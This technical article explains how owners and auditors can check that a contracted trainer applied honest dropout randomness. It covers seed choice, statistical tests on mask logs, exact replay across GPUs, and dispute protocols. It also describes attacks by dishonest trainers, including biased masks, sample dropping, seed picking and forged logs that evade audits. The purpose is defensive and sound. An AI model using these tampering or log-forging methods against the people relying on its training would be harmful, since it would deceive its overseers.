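An owner who leaves the seed to the framework can't be sure how it will be chosen. Prabhu and colleagues compared 13 frameworks and libraries. PyTorch, TensorFlow and NumPy normally take a seed from the operating system, which collects unpredictable events such as keyboard timings, but on 32-bit Windows PyTorch uses the clock instead. TensorFlow's version of Keras picks a number between 1 and a billion, a range small enough for an attacker to search. The standalone version of Keras, they report, uses the fixed text "global_seed". JAX requires the user to supply a seed.

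JAX has the most useful default of the group for an audited job, although Prabhu and colleagues worry that it leaves security to users who may know little about it. A seed from the operating system is hard to predict, but nobody can reproduce the dropout masks if the program doesn't record the seed.

The survey also found that most frameworks check only basic properties, such as whether the same seed gives the same output. They rarely test whether the numbers follow the intended distribution, and none reports running a full set of statistical tests on its generators.

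Prabhu and colleagues built a tool called RNGGuard to correct such faults without waiting for the frameworks' developers. It searches the source code for every function that depends on a basic random function, a search that would also help with step 1 of the contract. While the program runs, RNGGuard replaces the basic functions with its own versions. In *static mode*, it supplies a securely seeded generator wherever the program hasn't specified one. In *dynamic mode*, it tests samples of 100 random numbers against the expected distribution and warns when a correct generator would give such a result less than 1% of the time. When Prabhu and colleagues tampered with a function so that it drew initial weights from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one, the tool detected the change.

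Static mode increased the time to train a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for one epoch from 15 to 22 seconds, and dynamic mode increased it to 132 seconds. When the job included privacy noise, testing all the random numbers increased the time from 55 to 571 seconds. Letting training continue while the tests ran reduced this to 374 seconds, and testing only every tenth sequence reduced it to 108.

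RNGGuard helps protect against a careless or corrupted library, but a dishonest trainer can delete the line that loads it. Its usual remedy is to take a fresh seed from the operating system, which is unsuitable when an auditor has to reproduce the random numbers. It also may not cover dropout, since Prabhu and colleagues don't include the dropout function in their list of basic PyTorch functions and report no test of it.

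### Why the auditor needs a separate copy of the generator

The trainer may name one generator in the contract and run an altered version of it. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) showed how damaging a small alteration can be by attacking randomised smoothing. This method adds random noise to an input thousands of times and uses the model's outputs to certify how far the input can change without changing the output. The certified distance is valid only if the noise follows a normal distribution.

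NumPy makes each noise value from a 64-bit random number, and one of those bits determines its sign. Dahiya and colleagues altered the generator so that it made some or all of the negative values positive. In tests on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the strongest version exaggerated the certified distance by up to 81 times and more than doubled it for 18% of the images they compared. The mildest version, which changed far fewer values, exaggerated it by up to 18 times.

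Statistical tests need a lot of data to catch the mildest version. NIST, the American standards institute, publishes a set of tests for random number generators. The simplest, which compares the number of ones and zeros, rejected the mildest version in about 70% of trials with a million bits each. NIST recommends at least 100 bits for this test, but Dahiya and colleagues found that the pass rate didn't drop significantly until they used more than 100,000.

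An agreed seed allows a much stronger check. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the generator and compares its numbers with the trainer's one by one, so a single wrong sign exposes the tampering. The copy has to come from a source that the trainer doesn't control, or the auditor may reproduce the altered numbers. Choi and colleagues prefer exact checks for initial weights too, because a trainer can choose convenient weights that look random enough to pass statistical checks.

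### Who should choose the seed

The trainer shouldn't choose the seed alone, because it could pick one that damages the model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *zkUnlearner* that a trainer that controls the random choices can also select mini-batches that preserve the influence of data it was supposed to delete.

In the simplest solution, the owner draws a long random number as the seed and sends it to the trainer after they have exchanged hashes. This is enough if only the owner needs to be convinced. But an owner who wants to avoid paying could look for a seed that produces a poor model, and a regulator or customer would have to take the owner's word that this didn't happen.

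In *commit-and-reveal*, the owner and the trainer choose the seed together. Each secretly draws a long random number and sends the other its hash. After both hashes arrive, they reveal the numbers, check them against the hashes and combine them, for example by putting a 1 wherever their binary digits differ and a 0 elsewhere. If the owner has 1011 and the trainer has 0110, the seed is 1101. One honest party is enough to make the result random, because the other had to commit to a number without knowing the honest party's number. In practice, the numbers must be far longer than four digits, or either party could find the other's number by hashing every possibility. Each party should also include its name in the hash. Otherwise the trainer could copy the owner's hash, repeat the owner's number after the owner reveals it, and force the seed to be zero.

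Commit-and-reveal has a weakness because the party that reveals last learns the seed before the other party does. A trainer who reveals last and dislikes the seed can claim a technical fault and ask to start again. Making the trainer reveal first gives the owner the same opportunity, so the contract needs a penalty for failing to reveal.

A *public randomness beacon* publishes a new random value on a fixed schedule, so neither party chooses the value. Karamuk and colleagues use drand, a beacon that publishes every three seconds and is run by a network called the League of Entropy. Nobody can predict the next value unless enough members of the network collude. In their protocol, the holder of a private dataset registers hashes of all its items with several independent servers, and a beacon value that appears shortly afterwards determines which items the auditors see. A training contract could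 instead use the value as the master seed. The servers prevent a party from waiting for the value, preparing files to suit it and then backdating the hashes. One honest server is enough to prevent this, provided the auditor requires a receipt from every server on an agreed list.

Choi and colleagues calculate the seed from the data:

seed = H(hash of example 1, hash of example 2, …, hash of the last example, a 32-bit number chosen by the trainer)

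Changing one bit of one example gives a completely different data order, so nobody can fit the data to an order they already know. But the trainer also chooses a 32-bit number, which lets developers run several experiments and allows about 4.3 billion seeds. An owner could fix that number in the contract. Even then, anyone who supplies data could keep making invisible changes to one image until they got a suitable seed.

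| Method | What it prevents | What remains possible | Who can compute the masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner chooses | Seed picking by the trainer | Seed picking by the owner | Owner, trainer and auditor |
| Hash of the data | Fitting the data to a known order | Trying many values of the free number or small changes to the data | Anyone with the hashes and the free number |
| Commit-and-reveal | Seed picking by either party alone | Refusing to reveal; collusion to deceive a third party | Owner, trainer and auditor |
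| Public beacon | Seed picking by both parties together | Repeated or abandoned draws; a corrupted beacon | Anyone who knows the contract's formula |

With every method, the trainer learns the masks because it has to apply them. It seldom matters if the public can compute them too, since a mask reveals little without the data. An owner who objects can commit to a secret number in advance and hash it together with the beacon value. Verifiable random functions can also keep the masks from the public. But Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues warn in *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) that such a function always gives the same output for the same input, so someone who can influence the input may try many inputs and submit the one whose output suits them best.

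A beacon doesn't stop a party from entering the draw several times. In one of Karamuk and colleagues' examples, a dataset of 1,000 items contains ten bad ones, and the auditors see a random 10%. The dataset's holder has a 35% chance of getting a sample with no bad items. If the holder secretly registers the dataset five times and shows only the best draw, the chance rises to 88%. They propose that the parties agree on a name for the draw beforehand and that the servers accept only one registration under that name. The auditor also gets the registration record directly from the servers, so the holder can't hide a draw it disliked. A training contract could use a job number as the name.

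### What seed picking can achieve

Suppose that the precision of the plane class varies between honest runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points around the average of 84.6% that Yuan and colleagues measured. The 2 points are an assumption. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a trainer who runs the job many times and delivers the worst model can expect these results:

| Complete runs | Expected lowest precision |
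|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% |
| 10 | 81.5% |
| 100 | 79.6% |
| 1,000 | 78.1% |
| 10,000 | 76.9% |

A five-point loss that takes 100 runs to achieve is annoying but much smaller than the loss from neuron separation, which lowered precision to 65.1%, nearly ten standard deviations below the average. Under the same assumptions, an honest run would fall that low about once in 10²² attempts.

If an event has probability p in one run, the probability that it happens at least once in k runs is at most k × p. A billion runs would therefore raise a chance of 1 in 10²² to at most 1 in 10¹³. This bound gives little protection against common events. The defect described earlier appears in one run out of a hundred, so 300 runs give k × p = 3, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. The actual probability of getting the defect at least once in those runs is about 95%.

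A trainer is extremely unlikely to find an elaborate mask by trying different seeds. To hide one image from the example layer for one step, a mask has to drop all 4,096 of the layer's units. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the probability of this is 0.5⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 1 in 10¹²³³. The whole job processes 900,000 images, counting repeats, and a 64-bit seed has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. Even across all those images and seeds, the chance that any seed would hide a single image at any step is below 1 in 10¹²⁰⁰. If the auditor confirms that the masks match the agreed formula, sample dropping is effectively impossible in this layer, even if the trainer picked the seed.

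Milder manipulation is feasible, and the trainer can sometimes find a suitable seed without training a model. The CIFAR-100 job has about 450 training images of apples, and its last ten batches contain 1,224 images in total. About one seed in 260,000 leaves all the apples out of those batches. A trainer can find one by computing shuffles alone, which takes very little time per seed. Nobody seems to have tested how much this would harm the model. If somebody else picks the seed after the data is fixed, the chance of getting such an order is about 1 in 260,000.

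### One choice per run

A trainer who can choose a new seed at every step can influence the model far more than one who chooses only once. Suppose each step pushes the model towards or away from the apple class by a random amount with a standard deviation of one unit. Over 7,040 steps, most of these pushes cancel out, and the total has a standard deviation of √7,040, or about 84 units. A trainer who picks the best of 100 complete runs gains about 2.5 × 84 = 210 units.

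Now suppose the trainer tries two seeds at each step and keeps the one with the larger push towards apples. The larger of the two pushes averages 0.56 units, and these gains add up instead of cancelling. The total is about 3,970 units, 19 times as much, and takes roughly as much computation as two runs. Real steps affect one another, so the exact figures mean little, but the advantage of choosing at every step grows with the length of the run.

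If every step used a new beacon value, a dishonest trainer could reject a value it disliked by claiming that the machine had crashed and repeating the step with a later one. The contract should derive all the seeds from one master seed and require a crashed run to resume with the same seeds for the same steps. If new data arrives in stages, Choi and colleagues' method computes a new seed for each dataset using a number the trainer is free to choose, which gives the trainer a new choice at every stage. Using the stage number instead removes that choice.

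Owners sometimes want several runs, for instance to compare settings. They can number the runs in the contract, derive a master seed for each run from its number, and require the trainer to deliver every model. The owners then choose among the models. Several runs with the same settings would also show them how much the precision of each class normally varies.

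## Testing recorded dropout masks for bias

If the owner and the trainer agreed on a seed and a formula, an auditor can regenerate every dropout mask and compare it with the trainer's bit by bit. Many owners will have agreed on neither, so their best evidence is the masks that the program recorded during training. The auditor can't tell from these records what each mask should have been, but can look for patterns that dropout run honestly would almost never produce.

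The record must contain the masks and the index of the image that each mask row applied to. One test also needs the images' labels, and another needs the activations that entered the dropout layer.

### How much honest masks vary

Ordinary dropout makes a separate random decision for each unit and each image, so the number of drops in a group of n entries follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n coin tosses. With a dropout rate of r, the probability of exactly k drops is

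P(k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!) × rᵏ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The average is n × r, and the standard deviation is √(n × r × (1 − r)). The auditor counts the drops and calculates how many standard deviations the count lies from the average:

z = (drops − n × r) / √(n × r × (1 − r))

The group can be any set of entries, provided that the auditor chooses it without looking at the mask. These are the honest values for the example layer in the CIFAR-100 job, with 4,096 units, batches of 128 and a rate of 0.5:

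| Group of entries | Size | Average drops | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries in one full step | 524,288 | 262,144 | 362 |
| One unit, one epoch | 45,000 | 22,500 | 106 |
| One image, one step | 4,096 | 2,048 | 32 |
| One class (about 450 images), 20 epochs | 36.9 million | 18.4 million | 3,036 |
| Largest tenth of the activations, one step | 52,429 | 26,214 | 114 |

An auditor who runs thousands of tests will get some odd results from honest masks. Checking each of the 4,096 units in each of the 20 epochs takes 81,920 tests. If auditors flag every result that honest dropout would give less than 1% of the time, they will flag about 819 honest results. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the risk of any false alarm below 1%, the auditor flags only results with a probability below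 0.01 / 81,920, or about 1 in 8 million. That threshold is 5.3 standard deviations from the expected count, so an honest unit should have between 21,939 and 23,061 drops in an epoch.

Prabhu and colleagues do not describe such a correction for their tool RNGGuard, which warns at the 1% significance level. If it tested the example layer's random numbers in samples of 100, it would raise about 52 false alarms per step of honest training.

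### Total drops per step

In an honest run, the total varies by about 362 from step to step. The probability of a total of exactly 262,144, half the entries, is about 1 in 900, so it should occur in about eight of the run's 7,020 full-sized steps. A trainer whose masks drop exactly half the entries at every step is not using ordinary dropout. The published version of Yuan and colleagues' min activation attack produces this pattern because its algorithm calculates r × N × M and drops exactly that many of the largest activations.

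In the sample dropping attack, totals vary less than they should because only images outside the target class get random dropout. On CIFAR-10, this reduces the variance of the total (the square of the standard deviation) by 11%. The auditor can't detect this from a single step, but over the 4,212 full-sized steps of a 12-epoch run, they can estimate the variance to within about 2%, so the shortfall is five times the likely error. On CIFAR-100, only about one image per batch belongs to the target class, so the variance falls by just 1% and this test misses the attack.

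An attacker can easily pass this test by drawing the total honestly and then choosing which units to drop. The test is still worth running because it needs only one number per step.

### Drops per unit

The neuron separation attack reserves a tenth of the units, about 410 in the example layer, and keeps them off for nearly every image. A unit that is off for all 45,000 images in an epoch is 212 standard deviations above the average number of drops. Because the reserved units use up a fifth of the permitted drops, the mask can drop the other units only 44.4% of the time. Each of those units is dropped about 20,000 times in an epoch, which is 24 standard deviations too few.

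If the attack runs throughout training, an auditor can find the reserved units by checking the masks from a single step. The chance that an honestly generated mask drops a particular unit for all 128 images in a batch is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸.

An attack confined to one training step is harder to find. In the blind variant, the attacker picks ten similar images in a single batch and keeps the reserved units on for those ten and off for the other 118. If the masks are unbiased in every other step, each reserved unit gets only about 54 extra drops, half a standard deviation of its total for the epoch. The pattern is clear within the attacked step, because the probability that an unbiased mask drops a unit for 118 given images is 0.5¹¹⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁶.

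That figure assumes that the auditor knew which ten images to leave out. An auditor who doesn't know should calculate the probability of at least 118 drops among the 128 images, which is about 7 in 10²⁵. After a correction for checking all of the run's roughly 29 million combinations of unit and step, the probability of finding one such unit in an honest run is still only about 2 in 10¹⁷, while the attack produces around 410 of them. The auditor should therefore count each unit's drops in every step as well as in every epoch.

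### Drops per image and per class

The auditor can detect sample dropping without labels by counting the dropped units in each row of the mask, which corresponds to one image. An honest mask drops about 2,048 of the 4,096 units per image, with a standard deviation of 32. Dropping all of them is 64 standard deviations above the mean, and even the partial attack, which drops 70%, is 26 above. After correcting for multiple tests across the run's 900,000 rows, the auditor flags any image that loses more than about 2,230 units, or 54.5%.

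Grouping the mask's rows by label makes the test far more sensitive. The rows for apples contain 36.9 million entries over the whole run. If the mask dropped 50.04% of them instead of 50%, the number of dropped entries would be nearly five standard deviations too high, beyond the limit of 3.9 after correcting for 100 classes.

Suppose a trainer honestly draws two rows for each apple image and uses the one with more drops. The chosen row has about 18 extra drops on average, too few to notice in one image. Over 9,000 apple rows, the total excess is 53 standard deviations. An auditor can therefore detect repeated selection between honest draws if they test the quantity the trainer was selecting for.

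Dropout masks can be biased even when the total number of drops for each unit, image and class looks normal. A trainer could keep half of the units on only for the first 50 classes and the other half on only for the last 50. Each image would then lose half the units, and each unit would be off for about half the images. The trainer could add a little randomness so that the totals weren't too exact. Nobody seems to have published such an attack, but an auditor can find it by counting drops separately for every combination of unit and class. An honest unit is off for about 225 of the 450 apple images in an epoch, with a standard deviation of about 11. In this attack it would be off for all of them or none, which is 21 standard deviations from the expected count.

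### Drops and activation size

The min activation attack drops the strongest activations, so the auditor checks how many of the largest tenth in a step were dropped. Honest dropout drops about half of them, while the attack drops all of them, which is 229 standard deviations above the expected number.

A more general test calculates the correlation between the size of each activation and whether the mask drops it. For honestly generated masks, the correlation over n activations averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.0014 for a full step. Even a correlation of 0.01 would be about seven standard deviations from zero.

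This test needs much more data than the others. Stored at two bytes each, the activations take up 16 times as much space as the masks, about 7.4 gigabytes for the run. The program could calculate the correlation during training and save only the result, but the auditor would then have to trust that calculation.

The auditor also has to know which kind of dropout the owner ordered. Yuan and colleagues list several variants, including targeted dropout, which ranks units by importance and drops only some of the lowest-ranked. An honest run with that variant would fail the activation test.

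### What a mask log costs

Yuan and colleagues' objection that recording the masks adds too much overhead doesn't hold for their own CIFAR-100 job. At one bit per entry, the example layer's log takes about 460 megabytes. One saved copy of a standard VGG-16 takes more, about 552 megabytes, because it has 138 million weights at four bytes each. The image numbers add less than 4 megabytes to the log.

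Language models need far more space because they have a mask entry for every token (word or word fragment), in many layers. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps, using 32 sequences of 512 tokens per step and adapters on four matrices in each block of the network. Assume that the model has 28 blocks with a width of 3,584, and that each adapter has its own dropout mask. The record would then take

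16,384 tokens × 3,584 × 4 × 28 ≈ 6.6 billion bits per step,

which is about 820 megabytes per step and 82 gigabytes for the run. The training took about six minutes, so the program would have to write roughly 226 megabytes per second. An ordinary solid-state drive can keep up with that, though the log would be several times as large as the model.

Compression helps at low dropout rates. An honestly generated mask with a rate of 0.5 can't be compressed, but at 0.05 it contains only about 0.29 bits of information per entry, so the 82 gigabytes could shrink to about 24.

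The objection holds for pretraining a very large model. With 80 blocks of width 8,192, two masks per block and 4 million tokens per step, the log would grow by 655 gigabytes per step and reach about 66 petabytes after 100,000 steps. Few owners will face this problem, since developers of such models mostly don't use dropout in pretraining.

An owner who can't store the full masks can save the counts instead. For the CIFAR-100 job, one count per unit per epoch fits in a third of a megabyte. But these counts wouldn't reveal the one-off blind attack, and the auditor couldn't use them to answer questions that come up later.

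### Can an auditor prove that a mask was biased?

Yuan and colleagues also argue that an attack is hard to prove to a third party, because normal dropout might have selected the same units. This is true of any mask considered alone, since all masks are equally likely at a dropout rate of 0.5.

A pattern in the masks is evidence of an attack if the auditor named it before looking and it is very unlikely in an honest run. For example, at least one unit is off for 118 or more images in some batch in only about 2 in 10¹⁷ honest runs, but in almost every run with the attack. A judge or arbitrator can check that calculation without knowing anything about neural networks. Once the masks are on record, "bad luck" is therefore not a credible defence for the large attacks that Yuan and colleagues tested.

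An auditor who searches a log for anything strange will find something, and can't then calculate its probability as if it had been the only pattern considered. The contract should therefore list the tests in advance. To look for patterns those tests don't cover, the auditor can explore only the odd-numbered steps, then test any new idea on the even-numbered ones.

The third party must also be sure that the log is genuine, since an owner who doesn't want to pay could forge a biased one. To guard against this, the trainer should sign a hash of each mask during training. Even then, the statistics can prove only that the masks weren't properly random, not whether a bug, a corrupted library or a dishonest employee was responsible. The cause may not matter in a dispute over whether the trainer delivered what the contract specified.

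### What standard randomness tests check

The best-known test suites for random number generators are NIST's SP 800-22 and TestU01, a software library by L'Ecuyer and Simard. The NIST suite has 15 tests, each of which takes only a stream of bits as input. The frequency test counts ones and zeros, and the runs test measures how often the stream switches between them. Other tests search for periodic signals or for short patterns that occur too often. TestU01 offers larger collections of tests that work on the same principle.

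These suites can detect a broken generator, but passing them is only weak evidence that a generator is good. Dahiya and colleagues call SP 800-22 a measure of "badness and not goodness". Under NIST's recommendation, a good generator should pass each test on at least 980 of 1,000 streams. The frequency test rejected most million-bit streams from the mildest version of Dahiya and colleagues' altered generator, but that version still reached the pass mark on at least nine of the 15 tests.

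Even if the masks passed every test, the auditor would still not know whether the trainer had biased them. Suppose a properly shuffled set of images has two equally common classes, and the trainer switches off one unit for every image of the first class. The unit's record of drops is then the shuffled list of labels. It has as many ones as zeros and no regular pattern, so a randomness suite should not reject it, even though the unit was never trained on the first class. To detect this, the auditor has to compare the drops with the labels, which neither suite receives. Similarly, if the trainer chose the drops based on activations, the auditor would have to compare them with the activations, which the suites don't receive either.

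A correct mask can also fail the NIST tests, because they assume that ones and zeros are equally likely. A mask with a dropout rate of 0.1 would fail the frequency test. The auditor can instead run the suites on the generator's raw output, but this doesn't check how the program used the numbers.

### What a clean log leaves open

Weaker biases take more mask entries to detect. To detect a shift of d in a dropout rate of 0.5 at five standard deviations, the auditor needs about (5 / 2d)² entries. A shift of one percentage point takes 62,500 entries, and a shift of a tenth of a point takes 6.25 million. A single unit in the CIFAR-100 job has only 900,000 entries over the whole run, so the auditor would probably miss a bias of less than about a quarter of a point in one unit. It is doubtful that such a small bias could do any harm, since the partial sample dropping attacks that did lasting damage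 used rates of 70% to 90%.

The tests for class bias work only if somebody has sorted the data into the right groups. An outside auditor may not have the labels. A language model's training text may have no classes, and a trainer might target one customer's name or one topic. The auditor has to guess which groups matter, and each guess adds another test to the correction for multiple testing.

Seed picking passes every test here, because each mask in the delivered run is an honest draw.

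The most serious weakness is that the trainer usually writes the log. With trivial extra work, a dishonest trainer can draw an unbiased mask, save it, and then apply a different one to the activations. Signing the log or publishing its hashes prevents later changes but doesn't ensure that the original entries are true.

Xia and colleagues demonstrated this with another kind of record. In their system, the trainer reports the loss (the model's error) and the size of the weight update at each step, and commits to the reports with a chain of hashes. The researchers planted a false report at step 35 of a 100-step run, giving the size of the update as zero. The hashes were still valid, and the auditor discovered the false report only by recomputing the step, which gave a size of about 0.085. Their list of threats includes manipulated randomness, but they simulated only the other six types, so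 nobody has yet shown how well such a system catches a false dropout mask.

False records can also mislead an auditor about where to look. Xia and colleagues' system picks steps for closer inspection partly by how unusual their reports are. When the researchers replaced the tampered steps' reports with smooth, ordinary values, the system no longer ranked any of those steps among the suspicious ones. An auditor who skips steps because their logged masks look normal could miss tampering in the same way.

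A mask log is more trustworthy when the attacker controls only the dropout function, for example through a corrupted library, because the owner's own code can then record the layer's inputs and outputs. If an input isn't zero but its output is, the layer dropped that unit. Many networks set negative activations to zero just before dropout, and the auditor can't tell from the record whether the mask dropped those entries. The auditor can leave them out of the counts, because a zero activation has the same effect on training whether or not the mask drops it.

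A trainer who runs the whole job also controls the code that records the masks. A suspicious log is then strong evidence of a fault, since the trainer has no reason to fabricate evidence against itself, but a clean log shows only that the trainer can produce masks that look honestly generated. To check whether the program used those masks, the auditor has to connect them to the weights the training step produced.

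## Replaying the training bit for bit

The surest way to check that the dropout masks produced the delivered weights is to run the training again. The trainer gives the auditor the code, data, starting weights and seed. The auditor runs the job on another machine and hashes the resulting weights. If the hash matches the delivered model's hash, the two sets of weights are identical bit for bit.

The auditor doesn't need a log of the masks to replay the training, because the auditor's program regenerates them from the seed. If the trainer used a different mask at even one step, some weights got a different update, all later steps started from different weights, and the final hashes won't match. The replay misses only substitutions that have no effect on training, such as dropping a unit whose activation was already zero. The hash should also cover the optimizer's state (the running averages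 that many training methods keep for each weight), because later updates depend on it.

All this assumes that an honest replay reproduces every bit, which it can do if the auditor uses the same type of GPU as the trainer. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) repeatedly got identical models on the same type of GPU after fixing the seed, the software version and PyTorch's deterministic settings. Even with these precautions, different types of GPU produced different weights. An auditor using a different type from the trainer's would therefore reject an honest trainer's model.

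### Why two types of GPU disagree

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of binary digits and rounds whatever doesn't fit. In the 16-bit format FP16, the largest number is 65,504, and numbers of that size are 32 apart. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, add 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in two orders:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

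In the second line, the expression in brackets should equal −65,503. FP16 can't represent that number, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

Most of the computation in training consists of long sums like this. A GPU splits each sum among thousands of threads, and GPUs with different numbers of processing units split it differently. Memory delays also vary between GPU models, which changes the order in which threads run. The circuits that multiply matrices have their own undocumented rounding rules. When Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two lists of four numbers on two NVIDIA cards, the A100 returned 0.0020, which is correct, and the L40S returned 0.

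Two identical GPUs can also produce different results if the program lets threads add to a running total in whatever order they finish, or if a library times several versions of an operation and picks the fastest. Using four GPUs instead of two also changes the order of the additions.

The differences grow during training. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps on an AMD GPU and on an NVIDIA GPU, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The losses differed from the first step onward. The median gap on web text was 0.75% and the largest was 13%. The runs used a 4-bit number format, which exaggerates the effect, but Srivastava and colleagues also saw weights drift steadily apart in 32-bit training.

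Random numbers can also differ. Srivastava and colleagues found that the PyTorch function behind GPT-2's dropout didn't reliably return the same numbers for long inputs, even with the same seed, so they wrote their own dropout. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that an NVIDIA GPU spreads random number generation over many parallel lanes, and which lane draws which number depends on how the program divides the work. *OPEN-1B* instead uses a *counter-based* generator, which computes the random number at position i directly from the seed and i, so the number is the same however the work is divided.

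### Copying the trainer's rounding

Srivastava and colleagues made exact replay work across GPU types without forcing every GPU to add in the same order. To produce the 32-bit model the owner wants, their trainer computes in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits. The GPUs' results differ only in the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding usually removes the difference.

Rounding fails to make the trainer's and auditor's results match when they lie on either side of a rounding boundary. Suppose, for simplicity, that the program rounds to whole numbers. If the trainer's GPU computes 4.4999 and the auditor's computes 4.5001, the trainer gets 4, the auditor gets 5, and the runs diverge. To prevent this, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too.

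The auditor can't copy every direction, though. If the trainer computes 3.9999 and the auditor computes 4.0001, both get 4 without any help. The trainer rounded up, and an auditor who also rounded up would get 5. The trainer therefore records directions only for values near a midpoint. The whole procedure is as follows:

1. The trainer computes a layer's output in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds each value to the nearest 32-bit number.
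2. If rounding moved the value by more than a set threshold, the trainer records "up" or "down". Otherwise it records "ignore".
3. Training continues with the rounded values, and the trainer does the same for the calculations that update the weights.
4. The auditor repeats the run. Where its own rounding contradicts a recorded direction, it switches to the neighbouring 32-bit number on the trainer's side.

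The best threshold depends on the type of layer. As a fraction of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, where 0.5 is the midpoint, it was 0.305 for convolutions, 0.465 for ordinary fully connected layers and 0.499 for layers that only rescale their inputs. If values are spread evenly across the gap, the trainer records a direction for about 39% of convolution outputs, 7% of fully connected outputs and 0.2% of rescaled ones.

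Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on three NVIDIA cards, the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. For every pairing of trainer and auditor, the two runs ended with identical weights. Rounding to 32 bits without copying the trainer's rounding directions did not achieve this.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 23 million | 117 million |
| Job | Training from scratch on CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning on Shakespeare |
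| Directions the auditor had to correct, per step | About 25 | About 21 |
| Compressed log, per step | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Compressed log, whole job | About 7.5 TB (100 epochs) | About 43 GB (1 epoch) |

The last row is the size of the log for one step multiplied by the number of steps. Nearly all of this storage is wasted. The ResNet-50 log has about 456 million entries per step, and the auditor needs 25 of them, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones.

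The method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. These figures probably leave out the extra time needed for 64-bit arithmetic, which Srivastava and colleagues list as a separate limitation. They also report a training time of 11 seconds for GPT-2, apparently for a single step of 512 tokens, which is very slow for such a small model. An owner can expect training to take far more than 40% longer than ordinary training.

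A dishonest trainer could also falsify the log. Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use, finds n values that fall near a midpoint on both machines, and chooses among the 2ⁿ models that different rounding directions would produce. They argue that this gives the trainer little power, because switching GPU types changed the model less than reordering the data did. But they measured accidental rounding differences, not ones an attacker had selected, and small choices add up when a trainer can make them at every step. They leave the question to future work. The published correction rule also doesn't check whether the auditor's own value lies near a midpoint before copying a logged direction, so false entries could push many values that aren't near a midpoint to the wrong neighbour. The auditor should add this check.

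Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, object that the GPUs are not guaranteed to differ only in the extra digits. They also point out that the method has to compute at a higher precision than the model uses, while owners increasingly want models trained in 16 bits or fewer. Boneh and Srivastava have since taken another approach with Badash and colleagues, citing the amount of storage the logs need as one reason.

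### Finding the step where two runs diverge

A mismatch shows only that the runs differ. The trainer may blame the auditor, and an owner who doesn't want to pay may have hired an auditor who lies. Srivastava and colleagues settle such disputes with a procedure that Teutsch and Reitwießner designed for blockchains.

During training, the trainer hashes the weights at regular checkpoints. It then hashes these hashes in pairs and repeats the process on the results until one hash is left. The hashes form a *Merkle tree*, and the last one is its root. By sending the root to the owner, the trainer commits to every checkpoint at once. A tree for 10,000 checkpoints takes up about 640 kilobytes.

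The auditor builds the same kind of tree from the replay. If the roots differ, the parties compare the two hashes just below them. If the left-hand hashes match, the runs still agreed halfway through, so the search continues in the right half. Otherwise it continues in the left half. Each round halves the number of candidates, so 10,000 checkpoints take at most 14 rounds (2¹⁴ = 16,384). The search ends at two neighbouring checkpoints, the last one on which the parties agree and the first on which they don't.

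A judge loads the agreed checkpoint, recomputes the training up to the next one, and checks whose hash is right. If there is a checkpoint after every step, the judge recomputes only one step. Finding a step with a substituted mask in the 7,040-step CIFAR-100 job would take 13 rounds, and the judge could regenerate the correct mask from the agreed formula. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash within the time limit fails the audit.

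The owner can hire several auditors, and one honest auditor is enough to expose a trainer whose weights are wrong. Srivastava and colleagues call the approach *optimistic* because nobody replays the run unless the owner has doubts. The trainer still has to keep the rounding log for every job in case of an audit.

### Paying two trainers for the same job

Arun and colleagues apply an older idea called *refereed delegation*, in which the owner gives the same job to two or more trainers. If they return the same hash, the owner accepts the model. If the hashes differ, a referee finds out who is wrong. The owner can be the referee, because the protocol leaves the referee very little to compute. Most of the team works at Gensyn, a company that sells computing from many untrusted machines.

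In the first phase, the parties find the step where the runs diverged. Hashing a model with 8 billion weights and its optimizer's state takes about 15 seconds, which is too long to do after every step, so each trainer hashes perhaps 20 checkpoints in the whole run. After a dispute, the trainers rerun only the interval where the hashes stop matching, with 20 more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat this until one step is left. They rerun less than 6% of the job in total. With 100 checkpoints they would rerun about 1%, but storing the weights at each checkpoint would take a few terabytes for a model of that size.

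The second phase narrows the dispute to one operation. Each trainer lists every operation in the disputed step, with hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the referee looks for the first entry where the lists differ. If the trainers ran different operations, the referee compares them with the owner's specification. If they used different inputs, the referee traces those back to an earlier operation or checkpoint. The referee recomputes the operation only if the inputs match and the outputs don't.

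This suits dropout well. A dispute about a substituted mask in the CIFAR-100 job would end at the dropout operation, which the referee could recompute on a laptop from the seed and about 2 megabytes of activations.

The guarantee holds only if at least one trainer is honest. If all of them return the same wrong model, there is no dispute and the owner accepts it. This can happen without collusion. Two companies acting in good faith that install the same corrupted dropout library would produce the same biased masks and the same hash. Arun and colleagues warn about related faults, such as two trainers renting from one data centre, and the same caution applies to software suppliers.

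### Fixing the order of the additions

Verde also works only if honest trainers with different GPUs get identical results. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that makes every GPU add numbers in the same order. Multiplying two matrices requires many independent sums. RepOps computes these sums in parallel but adds the terms within each one after another, in a fixed order. The trainer doesn't have to keep a rounding log, but the GPU can do less of the work in parallel.

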